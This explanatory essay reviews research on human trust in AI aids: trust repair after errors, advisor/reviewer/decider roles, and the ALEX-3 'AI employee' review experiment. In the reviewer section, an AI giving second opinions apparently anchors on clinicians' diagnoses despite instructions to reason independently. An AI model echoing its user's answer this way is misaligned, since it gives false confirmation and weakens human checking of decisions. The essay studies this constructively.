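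Trust probably fell more for the AI than for the human. People had trusted the AI more while the answers were correct, and the researchers report no significant difference between the partners once the answers were wrong. They also conclude that a humanlike body might reduce both overtrust and undertrust, which makes most sense if trust in the AI changed more.

Even on that reading, the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that people punish machines more harshly. The result barely reached statistical significance, and trust that starts higher can fall further and still end at the same level. Participants also read that the human partner had answered the problems beforehand, while the AI and the robot supposedly answered in real time. Trust in the robot fell between trust in the AI and trust in the human, and only the AI and the human differed significantly, so the experiment can't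 establish that the robot's humanlike body affected trust.

Kox and colleagues found that trust fell by about the same amount after a mistake by a human or a robot. They sent 44 students on two simulated military patrols behind a guide whose job was to detect explosives. For half the students the guide was a soldier, and for the other half a four-legged robot. A researcher controlled both guides from another room. The guide steered the student safely around one explosive, but later another went off a few metres ahead. Average ratings of the guide's trustworthiness dropped from 4.0 to 2.9 out of 5, with no significant difference between the soldier and the robot.

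This doesn't necessarily contradict Madhavan and Wiegmann. Their explanation implies a steeper fall for machines because people expect more of them, but in this study the two guides started at nearly the same level. Before the explosion, students rated the soldier's ability about 4.0 on average and the robot's about 4.2. With only 22 students for each guide, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. Students also didn't find the soldier very human, rating him 2.7 out of 5 for human likeness, compared with 2.2 for the robot.

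In the main experiment of *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2023), participants chose, for each of 40 photographs, whether to name the emotion themselves or leave it to a partner. They never saw the partner's answers, so its errors could not affect their trust. They did see the partner's estimate of how long it would take, from 1 to 20 seconds. The longer the wait, the less they trusted and used the partner.

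The researchers also report that, compared with the AI and the robot combined, a human partner raised trust slightly without significantly changing reliance. But average trust in the AI (3.72 out of 7) was about the same as in the human (3.66), while trust in the robot was lower (3.30). People still handed the robot the most questions (28%, against 22% for the human and 19% for the AI), though differences of that size could be due to chance. An operator may likewise judge an aid by how quickly and smoothly it works if its mistakes surface only months later.

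### Apologies and explanations

Designers can also program an aid to win back trust after a mistake, which researchers call trust repair. Kox and colleagues tested two explanations for the explosion on the simulated patrols. In one, the guide admitted that it had given bad advice because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had deliberately chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. The guide acknowledged in both explanations that the student had been in danger, and every student heard one of the two on each patrol.

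The students rated three aspects of trustworthiness from 1 to 5: ability (competence at the task), benevolence (acting in the student's interest), and integrity (being honest and principled).

| Explanation | Aspect | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (weak sensor) | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
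| Choice (quickest route) | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the guide admitted an error, its perceived benevolence and integrity returned almost to where they had started. After it explained its choice, perceived benevolence fell further and perceived integrity barely changed. Students apparently forgave a faulty sensor more readily than a decision to put speed ahead of their safety.

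Ability ratings rose by similar amounts after both explanations. Some of that recovery might have happened anyway, since the explosion hurt nobody and the patrol continued. Every group heard an explanation, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of time. The difference in benevolence is better supported, because the same amount of time passed in both versions.

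Students rated the guide as more competent after the explanation than before it. This suggests their trust was poorly calibrated, because the guide had just revealed that its sensor could miss an explosive, which was a good reason to expect another miss. Answers to open questions suggest that some students judged the guide separately from its sensor. That makes sense for a soldier, who can pick up a better detector, but a robot's sensor is part of the robot. Kox and colleagues also suggest that accepting responsibility made the explanation something like an apology, and that recognising one's own mistake can look like competence.

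The researchers had expected the soldier and the robot to need different explanations. Hidalgo and colleagues had concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. In a version of the trolley problem, where pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley towards a smaller group of people, participants blamed humans for pulling the lever and robots for not pulling it. On the patrols, however, students reacted to the two guides in the same way and seemed to judge both by intention. The students were told to follow the guide throughout, so the study measured their opinions and can't show whether either explanation changed reliance.

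*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023) argues that attempts to repair trust depend partly on the belief that the offender can intend to change, so an apology might work better from an aid that people think has a mind. The paper distinguishes the effort to do better from the ability to do better, and in software the two can be completely unrelated. Unless someone has corrected the program, its apology doesn't help the operator predict whether its next answer will be right. The paper's argument is also in some tension with de Visser and colleagues' finding that humanlike repair behaviour largely erased the differences between humanlike and machinelike agents.

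Language models can apologise fluently, so this is a practical issue for chatbots. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (2025) cites research in which human likeness made a chatbot seem more honest, and people were then more willing to forgive it for poor service. It also notes that researchers have rarely studied whether this applies to repairing trust in AI medical consultations. The stakes are higher there than in customer service, because a patient who forgives a chatbot for recommending a wrong dose may take the next dose it recommends.

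How people interpret a mistake may matter as much as the apology. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) distinguishes between damage to trust caused by incompetence, by dishonesty and by neglect. It warns that a failure of competence in one area can lead people to doubt an agent's integrity in another. For example, a lawyer who finds an invented court case in a chatbot's draft will probably check the other citations if she sees it as a blunder. If she sees it as a lie, she may stop using the chatbot even for tasks it does well, such as shortening a letter.

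Evidence that a humanlike manner helps after a mistake is mixed. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a systematic review, reports that several experiments on humanlike features found either no significant effect on trust or an effect only under certain conditions. In one, whether an explanation was humanlike made no difference to trust. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (2023) argues in its title for judging an aid's messages by their content.

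By that standard, a good message after a mistake would restore trust where the aid is still reliable and leave it low where it is not. In the invented example above, if an apology led the operator to follow the machinelike aid 80 times instead of 60, she would make 4 more right decisions after a rare slip but 5 fewer after a real decline. She needs information that helps her tell which has happened. For example, an invoice checker that has missed a duplicate payment could apologise, or it could report that it doesn't compare invoices from different branches of the same supplier. With that report, the reviewer would know which payments to check by hand and have no reason to doubt the rest.

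## Assigning the AI a role in the decision: advisor, reviewer or decider

An organisation can give an AI a name or a face, or have it apologise, without changing the steps of a decision. It can also change those steps by setting when the AI gives its answer and what happens if nobody responds. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to read loan applications. As an advisor, the AI recommends an answer and the loan officer decides. As a reviewer, it comments on a decision the officer has already made. As a decider, it chooses an answer and acts on it, and the officer can at most approve or stop it.

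### Roles and levels of automation

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave human factors researchers a standard way to describe how people and machines share a task. They split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and argued that a machine can do a lot or a little at each. For choosing an action, they used a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, at level 7 it acts and then tells the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

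| Role | Who answers first | If the person does nothing | Who can overrule whom | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | The AI, unless the procedure asks the person for an answer first | Nobody makes a decision | The person can reject the advice | Up to 4 |
| Reviewer | The person | The person's decision stands | The person can ignore the comment, unless the AI has the power to block | None fits |
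| Decider | The AI | Level 5: nothing happens. Level 6 and above: the AI's decision takes effect | The person can refuse or veto at levels 5 and 6, and at best reverse the action from level 7 | 5 to 10 |

If a busy loan officer never opens an application, at level 5 the loan is not paid out, and the café owner eventually phones to complain. At level 6 the loan is paid out, and nobody may notice a mistake until the repayments stop.

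The scale has no obvious place for a reviewer because it describes machines that propose or act, and a reviewer responds to what a person has done. A reviewer that only comments leaves the officer free to carry on, but one that can hold a payment until a manager approves it shares authority with the officer.

An AI system's label may not match its actual role in a decision. If a bank calls its system an "assistant" but the system pays out whenever nobody objects within an hour, the system is a decider, because it can make payments while the officer is away and no one has reviewed them.

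An experiment needs at least four groups to separate the effect of a label from the effect of a role. Everyone would see the same AI output, but half would treat it as advice, and for the other half it would take effect by default. Within each half, some people would read that the AI was a tool and others that it was a teammate. Most of the experiments on roles varied only the procedure, so they show what a role does but not whether a label adds anything. In the ship-defence game described earlier, players with the "tool" instructions also learned that they could bypass their partner, so the game did not isolate the effect of the label.

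### What people and AI achieve together on average

Most experiments on people working with AI have tested the AI as an advisor. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

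The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. In one of the pooled studies, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In the same study, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Whoever has the final say can also do more damage by overruling a stronger partner than a weaker one.

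The type of work mattered too. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options, but gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of work was.

Comparing the human-AI combination with the better of the two working alone is a strict test. An organisation often doesn't know beforehand which will do better, and the higher of two noisy averages tends to slightly overstate true performance. Where the law requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with people alone.

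In a successor to this analysis covering generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the figures. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, which they call a "sanity check", so individual figures may be wrong, but the overall pattern closely matches the one that people compiled by hand in 2024.

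Both analyses examined whether dividing the work between people and AI helps. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided it in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour did significantly better on both comparisons. The researchers call this result exploratory because those experiments may differ from the others in other ways.

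The 2024 analysis compared experiments by features including the task, the type of AI, and whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence, but not by how the researchers described the AI to participants. Its averages are therefore a benchmark for the results of the advisor's procedure, but they can't show the effect of calling the AI an "advisor" or a "teammate".

### Advisors: answering before or after the advice

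In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered both before and after seeing the AI's advice. Office software usually shows the advice straight away, without asking for a first answer. This may cause anchoring, in which people start from the answer in front of them and adjust it too little. A designer can counter this with a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

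Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features online. The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals, and for each one picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the key ingredient. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of them also saw how confident the AI was. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

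When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people with a forcing function followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They were also right more often (27% against 8%). But people working without any AI were right on 49% of these meals, so the forcing functions only partly offset the effect of bad advice.

Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing functions and 56% without them, which was not a significant difference. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, the adjusted averages imply that people with a forcing function were right on roughly 67% of the meals where the advice was good, against 72% for people without one. This is a rough calculation, and the researchers did not test the difference. The forcing functions apparently made people more sceptical of the AI in general, which helped when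 it was wrong and hurt a little when it was right.

The three forcing functions also did not differ significantly from one another, so asking for a first answer had no proven advantage over making people wait. People who enjoy thinking hard seemed to benefit most. Among them, the forcing functions cut agreement with the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%, while the reduction among the others (from 50% to 37%) was not statistically significant.

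Professionals were less willing to change a first answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the company Mars to read X-rays of 40 dogs and say which of 33 possible findings each image showed. An AI estimated how likely each finding was and flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the estimates along with the image, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

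Radiologists who saw the AI's flags immediately accepted 71% of them, compared with 65% for those who made their own diagnosis first. The difference was small, came from a small sample, and met only the researchers' lenient threshold for significance. It came mostly from findings that weren't urgent. For critical findings, the two groups accepted 67% and 65% of flags. Only about half of the AI's flags matched the majority verdict of the experts who had labelled the images, so some scepticism was reasonable.

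The radiologists who diagnosed before seeing the AI's flags changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of the cases in which they and the AI disagreed. Yet the AI alone was right on 94% of findings, compared with 90% to 91% for the radiologists in both groups. On the findings with the most reliable labels, seeing the flags immediately made radiologists more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

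Both groups averaged about three minutes per image. But the radiologists who diagnosed first found the AI useful on 17% of images, against 36% for the other group, and said it slowed them down. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis feels like an interruption. If so, answering first protects people from bad advice partly by making them reluctant to consider any advice.

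A more selective approach is to ask for a first answer only when the person is likely to do better than the AI. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Who Should I Trust*, where participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They inferred the rules each participant seemed to use from answers to a few cases, and let the participant correct those rules. They applied the rules to similar past cases with known answers to estimate how likely the person was to be right. When the estimate favoured the person, the software asked for an answer before showing the AI's recommendation. Otherwise it showed the recommendation immediately.

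People who used this selective procedure were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for people who saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence, 72.1% for people working alone and 70% for the AI alone. The procedure also made people less likely to accept wrong recommendations, without significantly changing how often they accepted right ones. This is a better result than Buçinca's forcing functions produced, but people and the AI were almost equally accurate here, which leaves more room for each to correct the other.

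A bank would struggle to copy this method exactly because it learns outcomes only for the loans it grants. It therefore can't easily tell whether its officers or its AI are better at judging the applications it refuses.

### Reviewers: second opinions and critics

A reviewer responds to the person's answer instead of giving its own first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). In the system they built, the clinician and the AI each assessed a patient's case, and the AI gave its opinion first for some clinicians and second for others. The AI then wrote a synthesis that set out where they agreed and disagreed and commented on the differences.

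An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports that diagnostic scores were 9.9 percentage points higher when the AI went first, and 6.8 points higher when it gave a second opinion, than when clinicians used conventional resources. Both gains were clearly statistically significant, but the difference between them wasn't (p = 0.22), so the trial can't establish which order is better. The title describes the change as a move from tool to teammate, but the clinicians received a new procedure, and the comparison group didn't work with an AI under another name. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the effect of the word "teammate".

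When the AI gave a second opinion, it apparently anchored on the clinician's answer, despite instructions to reason independently. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that the researchers went back over 58 cases and compared the clinician's three initial diagnoses with the AI's. All three matched in 48% of the cases where the AI gave its opinion second, but in only 3% of those where it went first.

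This matters because people take agreement as confirmation. If a reviewer tends to repeat the first answer, a clinician with a wrong diagnosis may become more confident in it. Software can avoid this by generating the AI's opinion before the clinician enters hers, and showing it only afterwards. The clinician then thinks about the case on her own, and her answer can't influence the AI's.

A critic is a reviewer that looks for problems instead of giving its own answer, and a devil's advocate argues against the person's decision whether or not it is good. In a related idea, Miller's "evaluative AI" (2023), the system lays out the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. For the café owner's application, it might list her falling income against the loan and her ten years of repaying debts on time in favour of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*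 (2026) groups evaluative AI with cognitive forcing because both encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves.

Such designs remove the recommendation that people might follow blindly, but they also remove a useful signal. If a devil's advocate objects to every decision, the officer learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to judge each objection by its content. She may soon start to dismiss them all, which would be underreliance when an objection is sound. A critic that objects only when it finds a problem avoids this, but its silence can make her overconfident.

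### Deciders: approving an agent's plans and actions

AI agents can now carry out tasks as well as recommend answers, so people increasingly approve actions instead of choosing them. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed, for six simulated errands such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The study varied whether people could edit the plan or had to accept it. Separately, it varied whether the agent ran on its own or people approved or corrected each action.

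After each stage, people said whether they trusted the plan or the result to be correct. Neither editing the plan nor approving the actions made this trust more accurate. In each of the four groups, people's trust in the plan was appropriate about half the time. Someone who trusted every plan would have scored the same, because the agent's original plans were flawed for three of the six errands. Of the people who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they looked plausible.

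Involvement helped with some errors and introduced others:

| Errand | Problem with the agent's work | Correct results without the person's involvement | Correct results with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | The plan put both in one step, so the agent carried out only one | 0% | 10–13% (editing the plan) |
| Trip to Japan | The agent often chose an itinerary that did not fit the request | 3–6% | 22–23% (approving actions) |
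| Changing alarms | None in the plan | 89–95% | 75–82% (editing the plan) |

For the alarms, people made a correct plan worse by editing it, which is a form of underreliance. Over all six errands, the share of correct results did not differ significantly between the groups, and people who were more involved reported a heavier workload. The stakes were low, since participants earned a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result, and someone paying a real credit card bill might check more carefully. Still, the study suggests that an "approve" button is not a reliable check, because most people trusted the flawed plans even though they had the chance to catch the errors.

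Delegating open-ended work to agents looks more favourable. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o, another older model. Each pair had 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace. The agent could write and edit text, choose or generate images and send messages, but only a person could submit an advertisement, so the agent was at roughly level 5. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI until the task was over, so no label affected the results, although some participants guessed.

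People with an AI partner delegated 17% more of the writing than people with a human partner, made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves and produced 50% more advertisements per person. Independent raters judged their text better and their images worse. When the researchers ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team performed similarly overall. The findings on delegation come from the online task, not this field test.

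The 17% may overstate how much people chose to delegate. Ju and Aral defined delegation as the share of text the partner wrote, and their software prompted the agent to consider acting every ten seconds. A fast partner will write more of the text even if nobody asks it to. In the teams with AI, they also attributed any sudden insertion of more than ten characters to the agent, so text the person pasted in could have been counted as the agent's.

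People who delegated more produced better text but not better images, which is consistent with relying on the agent where it was strong. But the researchers didn't assign people to delegate, and they planted no errors that would show whether anyone checked the agent's work. Nobody in the study worked alone, so it can't show whether an AI partner was better than no partner. The results do suggest that people hand over more work to an AI agent without anyone calling it a teammate.

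### A loan file in each role

Suppose the café owner's income fell by a third last year because a flood closed the café, as a letter in her file explains. If the AI overlooks the letter and treats the fall as a sign of a failing business, it will wrongly recommend against the loan. Now suppose there was no flood, and her bank statements show payments on a debt she didn't declare. The AI then recommends against the loan for a good reason that the officer may have missed.

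| Role | Overreliance, when the AI misses the letter | Underreliance, when the AI finds the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | The officer sees "refuse" and doesn't read the letter | The officer has already decided to approve the loan and dismisses the advice |
| Reviewer | The officer approves the loan, the AI objects, and she reverses a sound decision | The officer approves the loan and treats the AI's objection as a formality |
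| Decider | The AI refuses the loan and the officer doesn't step in | The officer overturns the refusal without checking the statements |

The roles also lead to different numbers of mistakes over many applications. With the same invented accuracies as in the earlier example of people switching answers, the officer working alone is right on 70 of 100 applications and the AI on 80. Both are right on 56, only the AI on 24, only the officer on 14, and neither on 6.

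As an advisor, the AI helps most if the officer changes her mind at the right times. If she answers first and then changes her answer in only 5% of disagreements, as the radiologists did, she gets about 70 or 71 right, barely better than without the AI. If she behaves like the people in the ten datasets pooled by Berger and colleagues, who followed 34% of good advice and 20% of bad advice when it contradicted their own judgement, she gets about 75. If she accepts every recommendation without reading the file, she gets 80. That is the best total here, but she would have avoided 14 of the 20 remaining mistakes by reading the file, perhaps including the café owner's.

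A reviewer that forms its own opinion agrees with the officer on 62 of the applications, and they are both right on 56, or 90%, of these. She can reasonably take its agreement as reassurance. Suppose instead that the reviewer repeats her answer on half of the applications, like an AI that anchors on the first opinion. It then agrees with her on 81 applications, of which 63, or 78%, are right. The number of wrong decisions it confirms rises from 6 to 18. It also raises only half as many objections, so she has fewer chances to correct herself.

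When the AI is the decider, 80 of the 100 decisions are right if the officer never intervenes. If she reads every file and vetoes every decision she disagrees with, she corrects 14 mistakes but overturns 24 good decisions, which leaves 70 right, the same as if she had no AI. Her vetoes help only if she saves them for cases where she is more likely than not to be right. For example, if she vetoes 15 decisions and is right about 10 of them, the total rises to 85. She also needs time to read the files. If she can open only 20 of the 100 before the money goes out, about 16 of the AI's 20 mistakes will take effect before anyone sees them.

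The choice of role should also depend on the consequences of a mistake. If a bank's AI pays out a bad loan, the bank can lose the full amount, whereas an applicant it wrongly refuses can at least appeal. The bank might let the AI approve small loans by default but only advise on large ones, so that the officer has time to read the files where the bank could lose the most.

The bank could also split the work on each file between the AI and the officer. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that experiments might have gone better if the AI had done only the parts of a task at which it was clearly superior. Here, the AI could search the statements for undeclared debts, and the officer could judge whether an explanation such as the flood is believable. She would then have no overall recommendation to accept or reject, but she could still trust the search too much and miss a debt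 it failed to find.

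## Checking work said to come from an AI employee

Having a person approve an AI's work protects an organisation only if that person reads it first. In He and colleagues' experiment with errands, most people trusted an agent's flawed plans even though nobody had described the agent as a colleague. The ALEX-3 experiment by Wiles and colleagues is the most direct test of whether describing an AI as a colleague weakens checking, because all the managers reviewed the same drafts and only the stated author varied.

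### The managers and the dates

The researchers recruited private-sector managers through a professional expert network. All had at least two years' experience and reviewed documents like those in the study at least quarterly. In the first session, 1,261 managers answered a survey and checked a short document for errors, which gave a baseline for how well each of them reviewed. About a week later, 857 came back to review the five documents in 20 minutes. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 813 managers, 261 read that they had made the drafts themselves with an AI tool, 274 that ALEX-3 had written them, and 278 that a human employee called Alex had.

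According to Bedard's entry in the trial registry, the main session ran from 9 to 16 January 2026, a few days after the researchers registered the trial. The Star reports that Wiles came across the practice at a conference in October, which fits the January dates better than the date given for the session in the paper's preliminary draft of March 2026. HRD describes a version published in July 2026 with the same main result as the draft.

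### How the experiment scored a review

Managers flagged the passages they thought were wrong. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager flagged, and precision is the share of her flags that marked real errors. Wiles and colleagues combined the two into an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In an invented example, the documents contain 50 errors, and a manager flags 30 passages, of which 20 are errors. Her precision is 67%, her recall is 40%, and her F1 is 0.50. If she caught only 16 errors and still made 10 wrong flags, her F1 would be 0.42. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a manager can't score well by flagging everything or by flagging only the one error she is sure about.

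F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although a missed error in a budget may do far more harm than an unnecessary query. Some of the flags counted as wrong may also have been fair criticism of weak passages that the researchers hadn't planted.

The F1 results cover only the 713 managers who submitted reviewed documents and flagged something. Leaving out the rest could hide an effect if the "AI employee" wording led more managers to give up. But the share who submitted nothing was about 12% with the tool wording and did not differ significantly with the other wordings.

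### All managers, and managers at firms with AI on the chart

Across all managers, the "AI employee" wording had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The average F1 was 0.48 with the tool wording and almost the same with ALEX-3. A fall in F1 of more than about 0.04 would fit the data poorly, so the wording probably didn't make the average manager much worse at reviewing.

The effects appeared among managers who had said in the first survey that their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts ("org-chart firms"). The table gives the results with the tool wording and the change from those results with each of the other wordings. Changes are in percentage points, except for F1.

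| Outcome | All managers: tool | All managers: change with AI employee | Org-chart firms: tool | Org-chart firms: change with AI employee | Org-chart firms: change with human employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Errors caught (recall) | 41% | 0 | 37% | −7 | +5 |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 70% | −3 | 70% | −8 | +2 |
| Asked for further review, with a reward at stake | 46% | +3 | 50% | +22 | −14 |
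| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 59% | −2 | 51% | −9 | −6 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 | 19% | +8 | −20 |

At org-chart firms, both precision and recall were lower with ALEX-3 than with the tool wording. Based on the averages, for every 100 errors, managers with the tool wording caught about 37 and made about 16 wrong flags, while those with ALEX-3 caught about 30 and made about 18. This looks more like careless reading than leniency. If the label only made managers more willing to accept the work, they would flag less and would tend to flag the obvious errors, so precision would stay level or rise. However, the fall in precision is less certain than the fall in recall.

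Managers did not feel significantly more confident about signing off ALEX-3's drafts than the tool's, which suggests that greater trust was not why they caught fewer errors. In the HRD interview, Wiles says "It's not that they necessarily think it's so good", and suggests that managers see the checking as someone else's job. The same article also attributes the result to managers assuming that their organisation wouldn't give them a bad AI employee, which is a kind of trust. Telling managers how often ALEX-3 makes mistakes would address that assumption, while telling them that they will answer for its mistakes would address the belief that checking is someone else's job.

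### Weaknesses in the result for org-chart firms

If managers at org-chart firms made up 23% of those who came back, as they did in the survey, there were about 190 of them, or roughly 60 for each wording. The public part of the trial's registration does not mention this comparison, and the full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers planned it in advance.

The evidence is stronger for some outcomes than for others. The draft's figures show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals and so make effects look more certain. The p-value, calculated from the published estimates and standard errors, is about 0.004 for the difference between org-chart firms and other firms in how the wording affected requests for further review. It is about 0.03 for F1, 0.06 for responsibility assigned to oneself, and 0.07 for responsibility assigned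 to the AI, so the two shifts in responsibility miss the conventional 0.05 threshold.

The 7-point drop in F1 also depends on the statistical model's assumption that the F1 gap between org-chart firms and other firms is the same with the tool wording as with the human wording. The study's chart suggests otherwise, because managers at org-chart firms scored about 5 points higher with the human wording than with the tool wording. Their higher scores with the human wording raise the benchmark for ALEX-3's reviewers. A rough calculation from the published figures, treating the three groups as equal in size, puts the direct difference between ALEX-3 and the tool at 5 or 6 points.

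Wiles and colleagues also report a separate test against the human wording, to show that managers were not simply reacting to the word "employee". This test adds no independent evidence, because it is the same statistical model with a different baseline group, and its key estimates are identical to the original ones.

Org-chart firms tend to be larger than others, and their managers in the survey were more often in junior roles, which might affect the results. The researchers found that daily AI use, working in the technology industry and firm size did not produce the same pattern of effects, but they report no similar check for seniority. Managers at org-chart firms were also more likely to say that their organisation presents AI as a tool, a teammate and a way to speed up careers, and twice as likely to say that it discourages AI use (18% against 9%). Large firms may well send mixed messages,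 but some of these managers may simply have agreed with most statements.

Managers at org-chart firms were also unreliable judges of their own checking. In the survey, 66% of them said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of other managers. But in the experiment, when the work was said to come from an AI tool, they caught 37% of the errors, while other managers caught 42%.

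Even a solid result would not show that the word "employee" caused it, because the wordings also differed in how long the AI had been in use and whether it appeared on the chart. The tool wording also said "you used an AI tool", which makes the manager the author of the drafts, while in the ALEX-3 wording someone else had written them. People may check their own work more carefully than work they receive, whatever they call the drafter. To separate these explanations, researchers could describe ALEX-3 as an AI tool that had been drafting the team's documents for six months.

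The human wording has a similar problem. It described Alex as a recent hire from another company, which is a good reason to read his drafts closely. ALEX-3's description included nothing like that.

About a quarter of the managers with the tool wording also answered incorrectly when the researchers asked who had written the drafts, compared with about a tenth of those with ALEX-3. People who missed the wording can't have reacted to it, so the experiment may understate its effect on managers who notice it.

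### From the paper to the headlines

The researchers' employers and the press have often reported the result without its main qualification. Three of the draft's four authors work at the BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's research arm. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article, reports that in a study of more than 1,200 managers, those who read that an AI employee had done the work found 18% fewer errors. It doesn't mention org-chart firms. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, repeats the figure.

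More than 1,200 managers answered the survey, but only 713 have an error score, and perhaps 165 of those work at org-chart firms. Overall, the 713 managers caught practically the same share of errors with both wordings.

The March draft does not contain the figure of 18%. At org-chart firms, F1 fell by 16% and the share of errors caught fell by 19%. The draft's abstract describes the 16% as a fall in "error catching", although F1 also depends on precision. The abstract in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026) gives the same figure for org-chart firms. A Japanese summary of a later version, HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, gives 17%, also for org-chart firms. These percentages are all relative. Managers at org-chart firms caught about 30 of every 100 errors instead of 37.

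The Star, reprinting a *New York Times* story, reports that managers missed errors in work attributed to ALEX-3 that other managers caught when they thought a person had done it. At org-chart firms, this gap was about 12 points of F1, the widest in the experiment. Across all the managers, scores were nearly identical whether the work was attributed to ALEX-3, the tool or the human.

Some accounts also credit the experiment with findings that came from the survey. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, in a summary for the BCG Henderson Institute, write that "in a randomized experiment" they found that humanising AI can erode professional identity and trust. According to the draft, these results are survey correlations. Managers whose leaders already described AI as a teammate reported less trust in how their company would use AI, but they were also more optimistic and more eager to adopt it. In the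 experiment, the "AI employee" wording had no significant effect on worries about job security.

The employee wording didn't make managers keener to adopt AI either, but about 90% of those given the tool wording already wanted to, so there was little room for an increase. It did make managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee (about 69%, compared with 58% with the tool wording). Some firms may want that comfort, but it is different from using AI more or checking its work better.

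In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for the MIT initiative, Krass rightly reports that the differences between the groups were generally insignificant before he describes the result for org-chart firms. But he also writes that managers checked most carefully when they believed a human had done the work, which was true only at org-chart firms.

In Fortune, Kropp says people who work with humanised AI become lazier because they can shift accountability to it. The draft doesn't report how long managers spent on each document or how much they read, so laziness is Kropp's interpretation of why they missed errors.

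### Asking for a second reviewer

At org-chart firms, managers with ALEX-3's drafts were also more likely than those with the tool wording to ask for a further review when a reward was at stake. The researchers offered the review twice. The first offer was free, and 98% of managers with the tool wording accepted. The second time, managers who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Under these terms, 46% of managers with the tool wording asked. At org-chart firms, the share was 50% with the tool wording and 72% with ALEX-3.

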